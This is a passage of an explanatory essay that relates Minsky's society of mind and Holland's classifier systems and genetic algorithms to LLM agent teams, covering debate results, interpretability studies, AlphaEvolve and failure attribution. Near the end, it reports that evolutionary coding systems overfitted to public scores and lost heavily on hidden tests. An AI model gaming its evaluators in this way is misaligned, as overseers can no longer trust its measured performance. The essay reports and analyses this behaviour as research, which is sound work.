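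*The Cost of Consensus* (2026) compares debate with two ways of working alone. In one, copies of a model revised their own answers for three rounds without seeing anyone else's. In the other, a single copy made one attempt with ten times the usual limit on length and instructions to work carefully, try several approaches and check the result. These are the shares of correct answers on a set of hard multiple-choice questions:

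| Model | One ordinary attempt | One longer attempt | Revision alone | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 57.3% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 60.7% |
| Ministral | 53.7% | 70.0% | 65.3% | 62.0% |
| Llama | 46.0% | 46.7% | 47.7% | 45.0% |

Debate used 13 to 28 times as many tokens as the longer attempt and did worse with all three models. Results were more mixed on hard arithmetic problems, where Qwen solved 58.8% after a debate, 43.5% in one longer attempt and 61.0% with revision alone.

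Some results are more favorable to debate. *SVR-MAD* (2026) reports tests of six copies of GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, on olympiad mathematics and on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many subjects. The copies got 36.7% of the olympiad problems right by voting and 41.8% after debating in small groups. On the exam, they got 13.9% right by voting and 20.2% after debating. The debates used more than three times as many tokens as voting on the olympiad problems and nearly eight times as many on the exam, so more votes might have closed the gap. The tests also left out every question on which all six copies agreed at the start. Debate can't easily help with those, so leaving them out makes the average gain look larger.

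*RedDebate* (2025) reports that debate produced safer answers than self-critique, in which one agent repeatedly revises its own answer, even when both produced the same amount of text. A majority vote is less useful for safety, because a model's usual answer may be unsafe.

Mixing different models seems to improve debates. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, mixed teams overturned 63.7% of wrong first-round majorities, while teams made up of copies of one model overturned 42.9%. Copies are likely to make the same mistake, which leaves no agent with a different answer. According to *Statistical Scouting*, Du and colleagues found that debate helps most when the first answers are wrong in different ways. But a mixed team can also vote without any discussion, which takes less computation, so the gain from mixing supports using different models more than it supports debate.

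All these tests use questions with one correct answer that a single model can attempt in full, so they provide little evidence about jobs that a team can divide, such as searching a hundred documents.

### Which of Minsky's arguments survive?

Minsky insisted that agents be mindless because a theory built from intelligent agents would leave intelligence unexplained. By this standard, a team of LLM agents doesn't explain intelligence, since each member could already understand the question without the team. This is a serious fault in a theory of mind, but it doesn't make a product worse.

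Minsky's argument that agents cannot understand each other also fails for LLM agents, because they share a language. Zhuge and colleagues list this as a main advantage of their design. Anyone can add a model or replace one with a better one without changing how the others communicate, and people can read the conversation or join it.

But agents that share a language can still lose information in summaries, which Minsky expected managers to depend on. In the photograph team, the leader sees only what the organizer writes at the end. Suppose two vision models count four tags and the third counts five because one tag is half hidden. If the organizer reports only the count of four, the leader has no reason to ask for another look.

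Minsky's case for keeping agents apart has held up best. In his 1988 report, he wrote that the barriers between parts of a mind, which he called "insulations", are just as important as connections. Too many interactions cause "confusion and inefficiency", while too much insulation causes "incoherency". Ministral's results on the hard arithmetic problems are a good example of the first danger. The model got 24.7% right in one ordinary attempt and 48.3% when copies revised their answers alone. When the copies debated, it got only 20.7% right, which is worse than a single attempt.

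The evidence on Minsky's Principle of Non-Compromise is divided. He wanted a manager to respond to a conflict by finding a third agent with a different view. Another copy of the same model doesn't have a different view, and the results for mixed teams suggest that this matters. But a majority vote is the kind of simple weighing he distrusted, and it did as well as having the agents argue. Voting works when the right answers match and the wrong ones vary. It would be little use to Builder and Wrecker, who disagree about what to do with the tower rather than about any fact.

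### The forecast of 1988

Minsky also had a reason to think that training one big network would not remove the need for a society. He expected that when a single, highly connected network learned tasks that need different kinds of representation, "the internal interferences will become worse as the networks are increased in size". As in his example of the gene that serves both heart and brain, if two tasks depend on the same connections, changing those connections to improve one task will tend to damage the other. He wrote that such networks were good at making connections between things but "not so good at keeping them separate".

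Large language models are the best test of this forecast so far, and the forecast failed. One network can now translate, write programs, answer legal questions and write poetry, and larger networks have generally been better at all of these. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) notes that a general-purpose model from OpenAI solved a famous open problem in mathematics in May 2026, in a single attempt. Minsky would have expected mathematics to need a specialised agency.

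Interference does occur. A network trained on one task and then only on another often loses much of the first skill, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Developers usually avoid this by mixing many kinds of text throughout training. A bigger network also has more room to keep unrelated skills apart, which may be why interference did not grow with size. The tasks may also have conflicted less than Minsky assumed. Translating a contract and summarising it, for example, both draw on the same knowledge of contracts.

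He did identify a real weakness when he made the related prediction that such networks would struggle with step-by-step tasks, such as counting the objects in a picture. A language model still does badly at long calculations if it has to answer immediately. It gets around this by writing down intermediate steps and reading them back, which keeps the steps separate. On the hard arithmetic problems in *The Cost of Consensus*, Qwen's score rose from 25.6% to 43.5% when it had room and instructions to work longer, although Ministral got worse under the same instructions.

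Minsky thought networks would also be opaque, because once a unit has added up many numbers, nobody can tell from the sum what each one contributed. Other systems could then use the network only as a black box, and he concluded that such systems would tend to become unable to reason. Networks are opaque, but his conclusion did not follow. Zhuge and colleagues' organizer uses its vision models as black boxes and gets useful work from them, much as Minsky's own agencies use each other without understanding how the others work.

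### A society inside one model?

Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) looked for a society of mind inside a single model in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*. They studied reasoning models, which learn by trial and reward to write a long chain of thought before they answer. They argue that these models reason better partly because the chain of thought imitates a conversation between people with different personalities and expertise, and they cite Minsky as a forerunner.

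They gave 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics, science and other areas to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to ordinary chat models, including a close relative of each. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then read the chains of thought and counted four behaviours: asking and answering a question, changing viewpoint, setting viewpoints against each other and reconciling them. On one chemistry problem, DeepSeek-R1 interrupted its reasoning with "But here, it's cyclohexa-1,3-diene, not benzene." Its relative DeepSeek-V3 continued without interruption and got the wrong answer.

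After adjusting for length, DeepSeek-R1's chains of thought were 35 percentage points more likely than DeepSeek-V3's to contain a question and its answer, and 21 points more likely to contain a change of viewpoint. The gaps between QwQ-32B and a related model were larger. DeepSeek-R1 showed these behaviours more on difficult problems.

Kim and colleagues tested Gemini on transcripts of 1,196 human debates with the speakers' names removed. Gemini estimated the number of speakers well, and assigned words to the right person 82% of the time with two speakers and 69% with four. So Gemini can tell real speakers apart, but this doesn't establish that a chain of thought has several participants, because a mathematician working alone also writes "wait" and "but that can't be right".

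Kim and colleagues also changed a model's internal activity. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks this activity down into thousands of features, each ideally corresponding to something recognisable. In a small model derived from DeepSeek-R1, they picked a feature that responds to expressions of surprise such as "Oh!" in conversation. They tested the model on Countdown, a puzzle in which it has to combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, it can make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Strengthening the feature raised accuracy from 27.1% to 54.8%, and weakening it lowered accuracy to 23.8%. With the feature strengthened, the model's reasoning also contained more questions to itself and more checks of its results.

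In another experiment, Kim and colleagues rewarded a small model only for correct answers in the right format. Its accuracy on Countdown rose from almost nothing to about 58%. Questions and clashes of viewpoint became more common, though neither was rewarded, while reconciliation hardly increased. They also tested whether examples given before this training made a difference. Some models got worked examples written as dialogue, and others got the same problems worked as monologue. After 40 steps of training, one model, Qwen-2.5-3B, had reached 38% accuracy with the dialogue examples and 28% with the monologue ones.

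*A closer look at the societies of thought paper*, a mostly favourable review on the forum LessWrong, points out that the two Qwen versions ended up almost level. With a second small model, Llama-3.2-3B, the gap lasted: after 150 steps the dialogue version was at 40%, while the monologue version was stuck around 18%. The review adds that the experiment with the surprise feature can't rule out some other internal process that produces both the dialogue and the better answers. According to the review, conversational behaviour explains only about 20% of the reasoning models' advantage in accuracy.

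Work on similar features suggests another explanation. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) examined features that are more active on reasoning than on other text. Across 22 set-ups, 45% to 90% of these features became more active when the researchers inserted a few words typical of reasoning into text that contained no reasoning. They looked closely at 248 of the remaining features and found none that reliably tracked reasoning. Kim and colleagues chose their feature differently and described it as a marker of surprise, but their result could mean that a model that writes "Oh!" or "wait" is then more likely to go back and check its sum. Checking is very useful in Countdown, where it is easy to see whether the numbers add up to the target, and one person who often has second thoughts would get the same benefit.

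The best-supported conclusion is that writing as dialogue helps small models learn to solve puzzles. The evidence that the dialogue has distinct participants is much weaker. Kim and colleagues left open whether the model simulates a group or a single mind that imagines one.

Their idea is closer to Minsky's early thinking than to his 1986 book. Singh quotes the draft that Minsky and Papert abandoned in the 1970s, which starts from the feeling of conversing with oneself and proposes that "these discussions really happen" between internal "sub-persons". Most agents in the book are far too simple to discuss anything. Zhuge and colleagues mention a possibility closer to the book, that any neural network made of simple connected neurons could count as a society of mind. Neurons are mindless and send only signals, but Minsky expected a mind to consist of clumps of specialised agencies "rather than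 homogeneous networks", and a language model is mostly one kind of layer repeated many times.

### Do models catch their own mistakes?

Many LLM agent teams include a reviewer, such as an agent that reads another agent's code before it goes live. The reviewer is closest to Minsky's suppressors, which stop an action after the bad idea has occurred, and has little in common with his censors, which prevent the idea from coming up. A developer can get something like a censor only by changing the model's training or keeping certain information out of its context.

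A reviewer that is a copy of the author has the author's blind spots, but revision can still help. On the hard arithmetic problems, three rounds of working alone raised Qwen's accuracy from 25.6% to 61.0% and Ministral's from 24.7% to 48.3%, though some of the gain may come from combining several copies' answers. On the hard multiple-choice questions, the same procedure gained 9 to 12 points for those two models and less than 2 for Llama. One likely reason for the smaller gains is that redoing a calculation exposes a slip, whereas a model that misremembers a fact will probably misremember it again. For Qwen and Ministral, a single longer attempt at the multiple-choice questions matched or beat revision with roughly a tenth of the tokens, so the benefit may come more from extra work than from separate criticism.

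A reviewer also differs from the B-brain, which observes only the A-brain's activity and not the outside world. Herrmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?*, built something closer to a B-brain. They found directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to eight problem-solving roles, such as planner, solver, verifier and monitor, and tracked how strongly each was present as the model wrote.

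In one model, the clearest sign of a wrong answer was a monitor direction that was still strong at the end. But eight directions chosen at random predicted correctness about as well as the directions for the eight roles, so the signal may have little to do with monitoring. It is therefore weak evidence that the model suspected its answer was wrong and gave it anyway.

Herrmann and colleagues then used these patterns to intervene, as Minsky thought a B-brain might, by strengthening or weakening particular roles at particular points in the text. Accuracy rose by 1 to 4 percentage points in three models, but each was tested on 504 questions, too few to be sure of gains that small. In the fourth, Phi-4-reasoning, accuracy fell from 53.0% to 38.5%. The rules for when to intervene were fixed in advance and did not depend on how the solution was going, so the system could not detect when it was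 interrupting work that would have succeeded.

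## How did Holland's systems learn without a central controller?

Holland's systems learned by making simple rules compete for each turn. The winner passed some of its credit to the earlier rules that had triggered it, so a reward from outside gradually reached the rules that had helped to produce it. Minsky's Snarc had rewarded every recently active agent, but Holland's rules got most of their credit from each other. New rules came from a separate mechanism, the genetic algorithm, which Holland developed in the 1960s.

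### One step of a genetic algorithm

In a genetic algorithm, each candidate solution is a string of 0s and 1s, and the program needs only a way to score it. Suppose the strings have six bits and the score, or fitness, is the number of 1s. You could write down the best string at once, but the algorithm has only the scores to go on. It starts with a random population:

| String | Fitness | Chance of becoming a parent at each draw |
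|---|---|---|
| 111000 | 3 | 3 in 8 |
| 010011 | 3 | 3 in 8 |
| 000010 | 1 | 1 in 8 |
| 010000 | 1 | 1 in 8 |

In the selection step, the program draws parents at random, with fitter strings more likely to be drawn. Suppose it draws the first two. In the crossover step, it picks a random point and swaps the bits before that point between the parents. If the cut falls after the third bit, the offspring are 111011, with a fitness of 5, and 010000, with a fitness of 1. The first is fitter than either parent and the second is less fit, so the next round of selection will favour the first.

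The last step is mutation, which occasionally flips a bit. All four original strings have a 0 in the fourth position, so crossover alone could never produce 111111. In his popular article *Genetic Algorithms*, Holland gave a mutation rate of about one symbol in 10,000 and described mutation as insurance against a population that has become too uniform to evolve. He thought others' attempts to evolve programs in the late 1950s had done badly because they relied on mutation instead of mating.

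Holland argued that mating helps because every string is also a test of many patterns. The string 111011 contains 64 patterns, including 11\*\*\*\*, \*\*\*\*11 and 1\*1\*\*\*, where a star stands for either value. If strings that start with 11 tend to score well, they will leave more offspring, and the pattern will spread without the program keeping any statistics on it. Crossover can break a pattern up, but is less likely to when the pattern's fixed bits are close together. Only one of the five possible cuts separates the fixed bits of 10\*\*\*\*, while every cut separates those of 1\*\*\*\*1. Holland called the short, successful patterns building blocks.

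Researchers still disagree about how much this explains. *Adaptive Computation*, an admiring article about Holland's legacy published after his death in 2015, says his most controversial claim was that such principles really govern how adaptive systems behave.

David Goldberg, an engineer who wrote his doctoral thesis at Michigan, used a genetic algorithm to set ten compressors on a simulated gas pipeline. He described the work in the *Proceedings of the First International Conference on Genetic Algorithms and Their Applications* (Grefenstette, 1985). He encoded each compressor's setting in four bits, which gives about 1.1 trillion possible strings. With a population of 50, the algorithm came close to the best solution after scoring 1,050 strings. Engineers had already solved this problem by other methods, so the result is only evidence that the algorithm needs few trials.

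Designing a jet engine's turbine was harder, because it involves at least 100 variables. According to Holland, an engineer working alone took eight weeks to reach a satisfactory design. With an expert system, a program of rules taken from specialists, an engineer got twice the improvement in less than a day. The expert system then stopped making progress, because further gains required changing many variables at once. When an engineer gave the expert system's designs to a genetic algorithm, it took two days to reach three times the improvement the engineer had made alone. Holland concluded that genetic algorithms are good at finding promising regions, and that other methods are better for the final adjustments. Some recent programs keep the selection step of a genetic algorithm but have an LLM write the offspring.

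### Rules that post messages

Running a pipeline takes many rules that work together, but a basic genetic algorithm tends to fill its population with copies of one good string. Holland therefore designed the classifier system, in which each string is a rule.

A rule has a condition and an action. The condition consists of 0s, 1s and the symbol #, which means "don't care", so the condition 1#1 matches the messages 101 and 111. The rules share a message list, which resembles the blackboards of some AI programs of the time. The system repeats a cycle:

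1. Sensors post a message that describes the present situation.
2. The program compares every rule's condition with every message on the list.
3. The rules that match make bids, and the highest bidders win.
4. The winners post their own messages for the next cycle. Some messages also trigger actions, such as opening a valve.

Unlike an actor's message, a rule's message has no address, and any rule whose condition matches it can respond. Kornfeld's Ether worked similarly, but its assertions stayed forever, whereas messages in a classifier system last one cycle unless a rule posts them again.

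Suppose a system has to detect gas leaks from a three-bit message. The first bit is 1 if the pressure is falling, the second if the weather is cold, and the third if it is night. The rule 1## raises the alarm whenever the pressure falls. But on cold days the pressure also falls because people are heating their homes, so a second rule, 11#, reports that all is well. (A better system would also need to find leaks on cold days.)

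The message 100 matches only the first rule, which raises the alarm. The message 110 matches both, so they compete. In Holland's formula, a rule's bid is the product of a small constant, such as 1/8, the number of bits its condition specifies, and its strength, which measures its past success. If both rules have a strength of 100, the first bids 12.5 and the second 25. The second rule wins because its condition specifies more bits. Losing also helps the first rule, which keeps its bid and avoids raising a false alarm.

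In what Holland called a default hierarchy, general rules cover most situations roughly, and specific rules handle the exceptions, which may have exceptions of their own. He expected such hierarchies to form automatically, because the genetic algorithm can turn a successful general rule into more specific ones.

Holland was responding to a weakness in the expert systems of the time. Programmers wrote their rules in advance and fixed how much weight each one had, so the systems often failed badly in situations nobody had foreseen. Holland and his co-authors called this brittleness. In their 1986 book *Induction*, quoted in Bull's *Learning Classifier Systems*, they claimed that classifier systems could perform and learn without being brittle.

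They expected this for two reasons. First, a general rule can give at least a rough answer in a new situation. Second, new rules start out weaker than their parents, so they win only when no strong rule applies. In Holland's words, they "wait gracefully in the wings", and the system can experiment without disturbing what it already does well.

### Who deserves the credit?

Rewards often come long after the actions that made them possible. A good opening move in chess may help win the game forty moves later, and the system has to give that move some of the credit. Holland's method for doing this was the bucket brigade, named after the lines of people who passed buckets of water to a fire.

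When a rule wins, it loses strength equal to its bid, and that strength is divided equally among the rules that posted the messages it matched. If the rule's own message then sets off other rules, it collects their bids in the next cycle. When a reward arrives from outside, all the rules active then share it. Holland compared a rule to a middleman who buys from suppliers and sells to customers. A rule survives if it gains at least as much strength as it loses, and the system doesn't need to record the whole sequence.

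Suppose a simulated animal learns to get food from a cupboard. Rule A walks to the cupboard, rule B opens it, and rule C takes the food, which brings a payoff of 50. Each rule starts with a strength of 100 and bids a tenth of its strength.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| After round 1 | 100 | 100 | 140 |
| After round 2 | 100 | 104 | 176 |
| After round 3 | 100.4 | 111.2 | 208.4 |
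| In the long run | 500 | 500 | 500 |

In the first round, each rule pays 10. A and B each get 10 back from the next rule, so they break even, while C gets 50 from the environment. In the second round, C's bid is 14, so B gains 4. In the third round, B's bid is 10.4, so A makes its first profit, 0.4. The strengths stop growing at 500, because each rule then pays a tenth of its strength, 50, which is exactly what it receives.

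This example is simplified. The three rules always run in the same order and never lose an auction, and their conditions are equally specific, so they all bid the same share of their strength. Each has one supplier and one customer, except that A's message comes from the sensors, so its bid leaves the system. Only C is active when the food arrives. The genetic algorithm is switched off, and the payoff never changes.

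Even so, credit travels slowly in this example. The payoff first benefits C in round 1, B in round 2 and A in round 3. Holland pointed out in Grefenstette's volume that it takes about *n* rounds to reach a rule *n* steps back. The first profit is also tiny. C gets halfway from 100 to 500 in round 7, B in round 17 and A in round 27, so each extra link adds about ten rounds. In a chain of ten rules, the first would need nearly a hundred rounds to get halfway. Larger bids would speed this up, but then a single lucky or unlucky result would change a rule's strength more.

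Holland thought the difficulty was less serious than it looked. He proposed rules that stay active through a whole plan, such as one for going home. The route varies with where the car is parked and what errands there are, but a general "going home" rule can stay active throughout. In the cupboard example, a "getting food" rule would be active when the payoff arrived and would receive a share of it directly. If A's message had activated this rule, the rule would pass A a larger bid in the next round. A would gain in round 2, and so would the first rule in a chain of ten. But the system would first have to find such a rule, and Holland left that to the genetic algorithm.

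### Rules that cheat

A market of rules can also reward rules that do nothing useful, such as a parasite that posts the message "the cupboard is open" without opening anything. If rule C acts only when it gets this message and the animal's eyes confirm it, the parasite would pay its bid and get nothing back. Its strength would drop from 100 to 90, then to 81, until it could no longer compete.

Holland's 1985 paper mentioned a more difficult case but did not analyse it. Suppose the parasite posts its message just as B really opens the cupboard. C then splits its bid between the two. In the long run C pays 50 a round, so B gets only 25 and its strength settles at 250 instead of 500. The parasite earns as much as B, although the animal would get the food without it. C's payments don't depend on which supplier did the work, because C pays for messages and not for results.

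### The link to reinforcement learning

In round 3 of the cupboard example, A's strength rises from 100 to 100.4, a tenth of the way to B's strength of 104. A rule's strength is an estimate of its value, and in each round that estimate moves a little towards the estimate for the rule that follows it.

Holland's scheme is very close to temporal-difference learning, which Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed in the 1980s and which later became central to reinforcement learning, the study of learning by trial and reward. A temporal-difference learner playing chess updates its estimate of a position as soon as it reaches the next one, using its estimate of that next position instead of waiting for the final result. Bull describes Holland's scheme as a form of TD(0), the simplest version of the method. Both methods descend from Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program, which adjusted its evaluation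 of a position by looking at later ones, and Holland credited Samuel with recognising the problem.

The usual temporal-difference method also discounts later rewards, which the bucket brigade does not. All three rules in the example tend to 500, and so would the rules in a chain of thirty, so the strengths don't favor a short route to the food. With a discount of 0.9 per step, the strengths would settle at 405, 450 and 500, and a shorter chain would start from a higher strength. Stewart Wilson, a researcher at the Rowland Institute for Science in Massachusetts, ran into this problem with an artificial animal that searched for food on a grid of 18 by 58 squares. He added a discount of this kind to a simplified classifier system in 1994.

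### What went wrong in practice?

Goldberg also trained a classifier system to run the simulated pipeline and detect leaks. It started with random rules and received a reward from a scoring program after each action. It did better than random choice with or without the genetic algorithm, and best with it. Without the algorithm, the system detected a larger share of the leaks, but only because it raised so many false alarms.

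The system succeeded with 60 rules, but this was a weak test of the bucket brigade. The scoring program evaluated each action immediately, so credit seldom had to pass along a long chain of rules.

Other researchers had trouble getting the full design to work as Holland described. Wilson and Goldberg reviewed the difficulties in 1989, and interest in the field declined. Smith (2008), in *Subjective Expectations in Learning Classifier Systems*, singles out two weaknesses, default hierarchies and long chains, which were supposed to make the systems flexible and far-sighted.

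The trouble with default hierarchies follows from Holland's formula. Suppose each correct report in the leak example earns 50. A rule's strength settles where its bid equals its average income. The general rule bids 1/8 of its strength, so it settles at 400, while the exception bids 1/4 and settles at 200. Both now bid 50, so the exception no longer outbids the general rule. When the general rule wins on a cold day, it raises a false alarm and loses its bid, and the exception then wins until the general rule recovers. The genetic algorithm makes the problem worse because it chooses parents by strength, and the general rule is twice as strong.

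In a long chain, the effect of a change reaches the early rules late and weakened. If the cupboard no longer held food, C's strength would start to fall at once, but A would stay near full strength for many rounds, and the system would keep walking there. Smith attributes both weaknesses to rules bidding their average income and ignoring how much it varies.

A third problem is that strength doesn't distinguish a reliable rule from an erratic one. A rule that earns 50 every time ends up as strong as a rule that earns 100 half the time and nothing otherwise. The erratic rule probably covers two situations that need different actions, so a good system would split it in two.

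Holland's first classifier system, which he built with Judith Reitman in 1978, was less vulnerable to this. It rated each rule by how well it predicted the reward, and rules that predicted too much reward lost most of their rating. The system learned a small maze, then learned a larger one faster than a system that had not been trained on the first. Holland replaced this rating scheme with the bucket brigade in 1980. Bull (2014), in *A Brief History of Learning Classifier Systems*, considers this perhaps the most significant change between the two designs.

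### XCS

Wilson returned to accuracy in 1995 with XCS, the "extended classifier system". Each XCS rule predicts the reward for taking its action, and the error of its past predictions is recorded. The system chooses an action by averaging the predictions of the matching rules, with more weight on the accurate ones, and sometimes picks one at random to explore. The genetic algorithm then breeds the most accurate rules among those that proposed the chosen action.

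In XCS the erratic rule does badly because its prediction of 50 is wrong every time. A rule that correctly predicts a reward of zero is valuable because the system can use it to avoid unrewarded actions. XCS also favours general rules without giving them a bonus. If two rules are equally accurate, the more general one matches more situations, so it gets more chances to breed and gradually replaces the other.

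XCS solved several standard test problems optimally, and researchers have used it and its descendants widely for data mining, partly because people can read the rules it finds. But Bull cites a comparison in which Wilson's simpler 1994 system did better on some noisy problems. Heider, Pätzel and Wagner, in *An Overview of LCS Research from 2021 to 2022*, describe a small field that still held a yearly workshop.

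The XCS rules no longer post messages for each other, because Wilson had removed the shared list from his systems in the 1980s. They still compete and reproduce, but one rule can affect which rules act next only by changing the environment. Credit still passes backwards from one step to the next, by a method based on Q-learning, a descendant of temporal-difference learning. The version of Holland's design that worked best had therefore given up much of the communication that made it a society. This loss matters in mazes where two places look identical, because a system without memory can't tell them apart. Later researchers gave XCS a small internal memory to deal with this.

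### From rules to cities

Beyond classifier systems, Holland wanted to explain economies, immune systems, ecosystems and brains. He thought these were all complex adaptive systems, in which many agents keep changing their behaviour in response to each other. In the early 1980s he joined a group of physicists, economists and biologists whose discussions shaped the Santa Fe Institute, a complexity research centre in New Mexico. Holland thought that a system in stable equilibrium was practically dead, whereas economists usually looked for the equilibrium at which a market would settle.

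*Hidden Order* (1995) lists four properties and three mechanisms that such systems share. A city's food supply, which nobody plans as a whole, has all seven:

| | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregation (property) | agents form larger units that act like agents | farms join a cooperative |
| Nonlinearity (property) | effects don't simply add up | closing one bridge does little; closing two stops deliveries |
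| Flows (property) | goods, money or information pass through a network | milk goes to the shops and money comes back |
| Diversity (property) | agents fill different niches | a night market serves people on late shifts |
| Tagging (mechanism) | visible marks help agents choose whom to deal with | a label that says "organic" |
| Internal models (mechanism) | agents act on what they expect | a shop orders ice cream before a heatwave |
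| Building blocks (mechanism) | agents combine tested parts in new ways | a café makes a new dish from familiar ingredients |

Some of these ideas came directly from the earlier systems. Building blocks are the short patterns that a genetic algorithm spreads, and a default hierarchy is an internal model. Holland had also proposed tags for classifier systems. A tag was an extra string of bits in a rule's message and in other rules' conditions. Rules with matching tags could form a chain even though messages had no addresses.

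Tags let agents be selective without knowing much about each other, but other agents can imitate the tags. A shopper can use a label to pick out organic food without visiting the farm, but a dishonest farm can print the same label. The message about the cupboard has the same weakness, since a parasite could copy it.

### Echo

Holland built a computer model called Echo to explore these ideas. Its agents live in a simulated world with a limited supply of resources. Each agent has tags that others can detect and hidden preferences for which tags to respond to. When two agents meet, their tags and preferences determine whether they fight, trade or mate. An agent reproduces once it has collected enough resources to copy itself, and mutation and crossover change the tags and preferences of its offspring.

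Echo has less central control than a classifier system. In the leak detector, a programmer decided what counted as success, the program compared all the bids, and the genetic algorithm worked on the whole population. In Echo, nobody scores the agents. The traits that help an agent survive depend on which other agents are around, and they change as those agents evolve.

According to *Adaptive Computation*, runs that began with a single minimal agent produced trading relationships, groups that depended on each other, and agents that deceived competitors by mimicry. The stable populations also reproduced the Preston curve, a well-known pattern in ecology that describes how common the species in a region are, with most of them being rare.

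In a related project from the early 1990s, Holland and several economists simulated a stock market. The simulated traders used rules to forecast prices and revised those rules according to how well they had worked. Some traders began to follow trends, and the market had bubbles and crashes, which were difficult to explain with the standard theory because it assumed that all investors were fully rational.

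### Does the theory predict anything?

A common objection is that the theory of complex adaptive systems explains a lot after the fact but predicts very little. The seven features fit a city, a rainforest and an immune system, but you can't use them to predict which shops will close next year or to work out what evidence would show that a city is not a complex adaptive system. *Adaptive Computation* describes a similar list of properties from the Santa Fe discussions as "far from a formal characterization".

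The match with the Preston curve doesn't resolve this objection. Ecologists can get similar curves from models in which no species is better adapted than any other, so we can't conclude from the match that Echo's agents and real species follow the same mechanisms.

Holland used these models to find out which mechanisms are sufficient to produce a kind of behaviour, not to forecast particular events. The stock market model shows that bubbles can arise from traders who learn, without bad news from outside or anyone trying to manipulate prices. This is a useful argument against theories that rule out bubbles, but it doesn't show that real bubbles start this way.

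The model could still support a testable prediction. If learning causes the bubbles, they should be more common in markets where traders often revise their methods than in otherwise similar markets where traders rarely do. The seven features alone don't imply anything that specific. Classifier systems were easier to test because they were built to perform a task. When the default hierarchies failed, Wilson could measure the failure and change the design.

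## Where do Holland's ideas appear in LLM agent systems?

Holland's influence on LLM systems is clearest in programs that use evolutionary search, as his genetic algorithm did. A 2026 system whose agents pay each other is also an acknowledged descendant of his bucket brigade. Research on which agent caused a team to fail addresses the same problem as the bucket brigade, but apparently without drawing on Holland.

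### Evolution with a language model

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, improves programs by selection. The user supplies a starting program and an evaluator, which is code that runs and scores each candidate. AlphaEvolve keeps a growing population of programs and uses language models, originally two versions of Gemini 2.0, to write new ones.

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, illustrate one cycle with a program that trains a neural network to classify images:

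1. The system draws a parent from the population, in this case a program whose network is 86.2% accurate, and other programs as inspiration.
2. It puts them into a prompt with their scores and asks for an improvement.
3. The model replies that a larger network would do better, and writes edits that add layers and change the training method.
4. The system applies the edits to the parent, which produces a child.
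5. The evaluator scores the child, and the system stores it in the population for later cycles.

AlphaEvolve tries to keep its population varied by borrowing from methods that save the best candidate of each of several kinds and evolve separate groups in parallel.

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two four-by-four matrices, or grids of numbers. The school method takes 64 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that takes 49, and AlphaEvolve found one that takes 48 for matrices of complex numbers. Methods with fewer than 49 already existed, but they don't work recursively on larger matrices. Recursion treats a large matrix as a grid of smaller ones, so the small saving is repeated at every level. Multiplying two 16-by-16 matrices takes 48 × 48 = 2,304 multiplications instead of 49 × 49 = 2,401.

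AlphaEvolve evolved a program that searches for multiplication methods, rather than evolving a method directly. The evaluator scored each version of the program by how few multiplications its methods needed. The improvements took 15 mutations and included a penalty for values that were not close to whole or half numbers, which pushed the search towards exact methods. On more than 50 other mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known answer about 75% of the time and beat it about 20% of the time.

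Novikov and colleagues place their system in the tradition of genetic programming, which evolves programs instead of strings of bits. They cite John Koza, who developed the field after earning his doctorate under Holland, but they don't cite Holland himself.

### What the language model changes

Holland's random mutations work for strings of bits because every string is valid, but changing a random character in a program usually stops it from running. Earlier researchers in genetic programming therefore wrote mutation rules by hand, which was difficult and could miss important features of a problem. An LLM can read a program and its score and suggest a change that a programmer might try. It can also read several programs at once and combine their ideas, a role that crossover played in Holland's algorithm.

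Selection still matters in AlphaEvolve. When Novikov and colleagues gave the models the same starting program every time, so that improvements could not accumulate, the results were worse on both problems they tested. Better models also help. AlphaEvolve needs thousands of attempts, while its predecessor, FunSearch, used small models and needed millions.

An LLM's mutations have their own biases, though. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) examined 121 runs, each with 100 rounds of search, from four similar systems. The most common edit was to adjust numerical settings, although changes to a program's structure or efficiency were more likely to raise its score. About 30% of the lines that the models added were exact copies of lines the search had deleted earlier. The best program was typically only four to six generations from the starting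 one, so most of the search went into branches that didn't produce it.

Selection also favours whatever the evaluator measures. Pelleriti and colleagues found that two of the four systems had overfitted to the public scores on at least 30% of the programming-contest problems, which had a hidden final test. On one problem, a system raised its public score but lost 1,610 rating points on the hidden test.

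Several open-source systems now use the same approach. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports that one such system matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks. Google DeepMind's progress report *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the company regularly uses AlphaEvolve in designing its next AI chips. It also reports that AlphaEvolve improved a model for managing electricity grids, raising the share of cases in which the model finds workable solutions from 14% to over 88%.

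### Which agent made the team fail?

Suppose the team that investigated the slow online shop blames the wrong change. The owner knows that the answer was wrong, but not whether the worker that read the logs got the time wrong, the worker that read the code missed the change that caused the slowdown, or the orchestrator ignored a correct report.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, defined the decisive error as the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. They collected 184 failures from 127 LLM agent teams that tried to answer questions using tools such as web browsers. Three specialists spent a total of 84 hours labelling the agent and step at fault, and each was unsure about 15% to 30% of the labels.

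Zhang and colleagues then had GPT-4o look for the errors in three ways. It read the whole log at once, read it one step at a time until it found a mistake, or repeatedly chose the half of the log that seemed to contain the error. These are the averages across the two kinds of team they studied, with and without access to the correct answer:

| Method | Right agent | Exact step |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% |
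| Whole log at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| One step at a time | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Repeated halving | 40.5% | 13.6% |

GPT-4o was much better than chance at naming the agent that made the decisive error, but barely better than chance at finding the step where it happened. Accuracy also fell as the logs got longer. In logs with 93 to 130 steps, all three methods found almost none of the decisive errors.

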